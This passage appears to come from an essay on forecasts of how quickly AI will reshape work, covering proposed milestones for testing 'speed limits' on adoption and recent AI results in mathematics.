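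Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and for AI that does more than half of AI research. If both happened and most other industries still changed slowly, that would be strong evidence for the speed limits. A jump in AI's share of working hours within a year or two of either milestone, in hospitals and law firms as well as software companies, would be strong evidence against them.

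One prediction shared by all five forecasters in Asterisk has already turned out to be too cautious. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. Mathematics is unusually favorable to AI because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory, a customer or a change in anybody's working day. Those things still determine how quickly AI affects most people. Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, came back in September from several weeks away and wrote in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* that it would have been easy not to think about AI at all.
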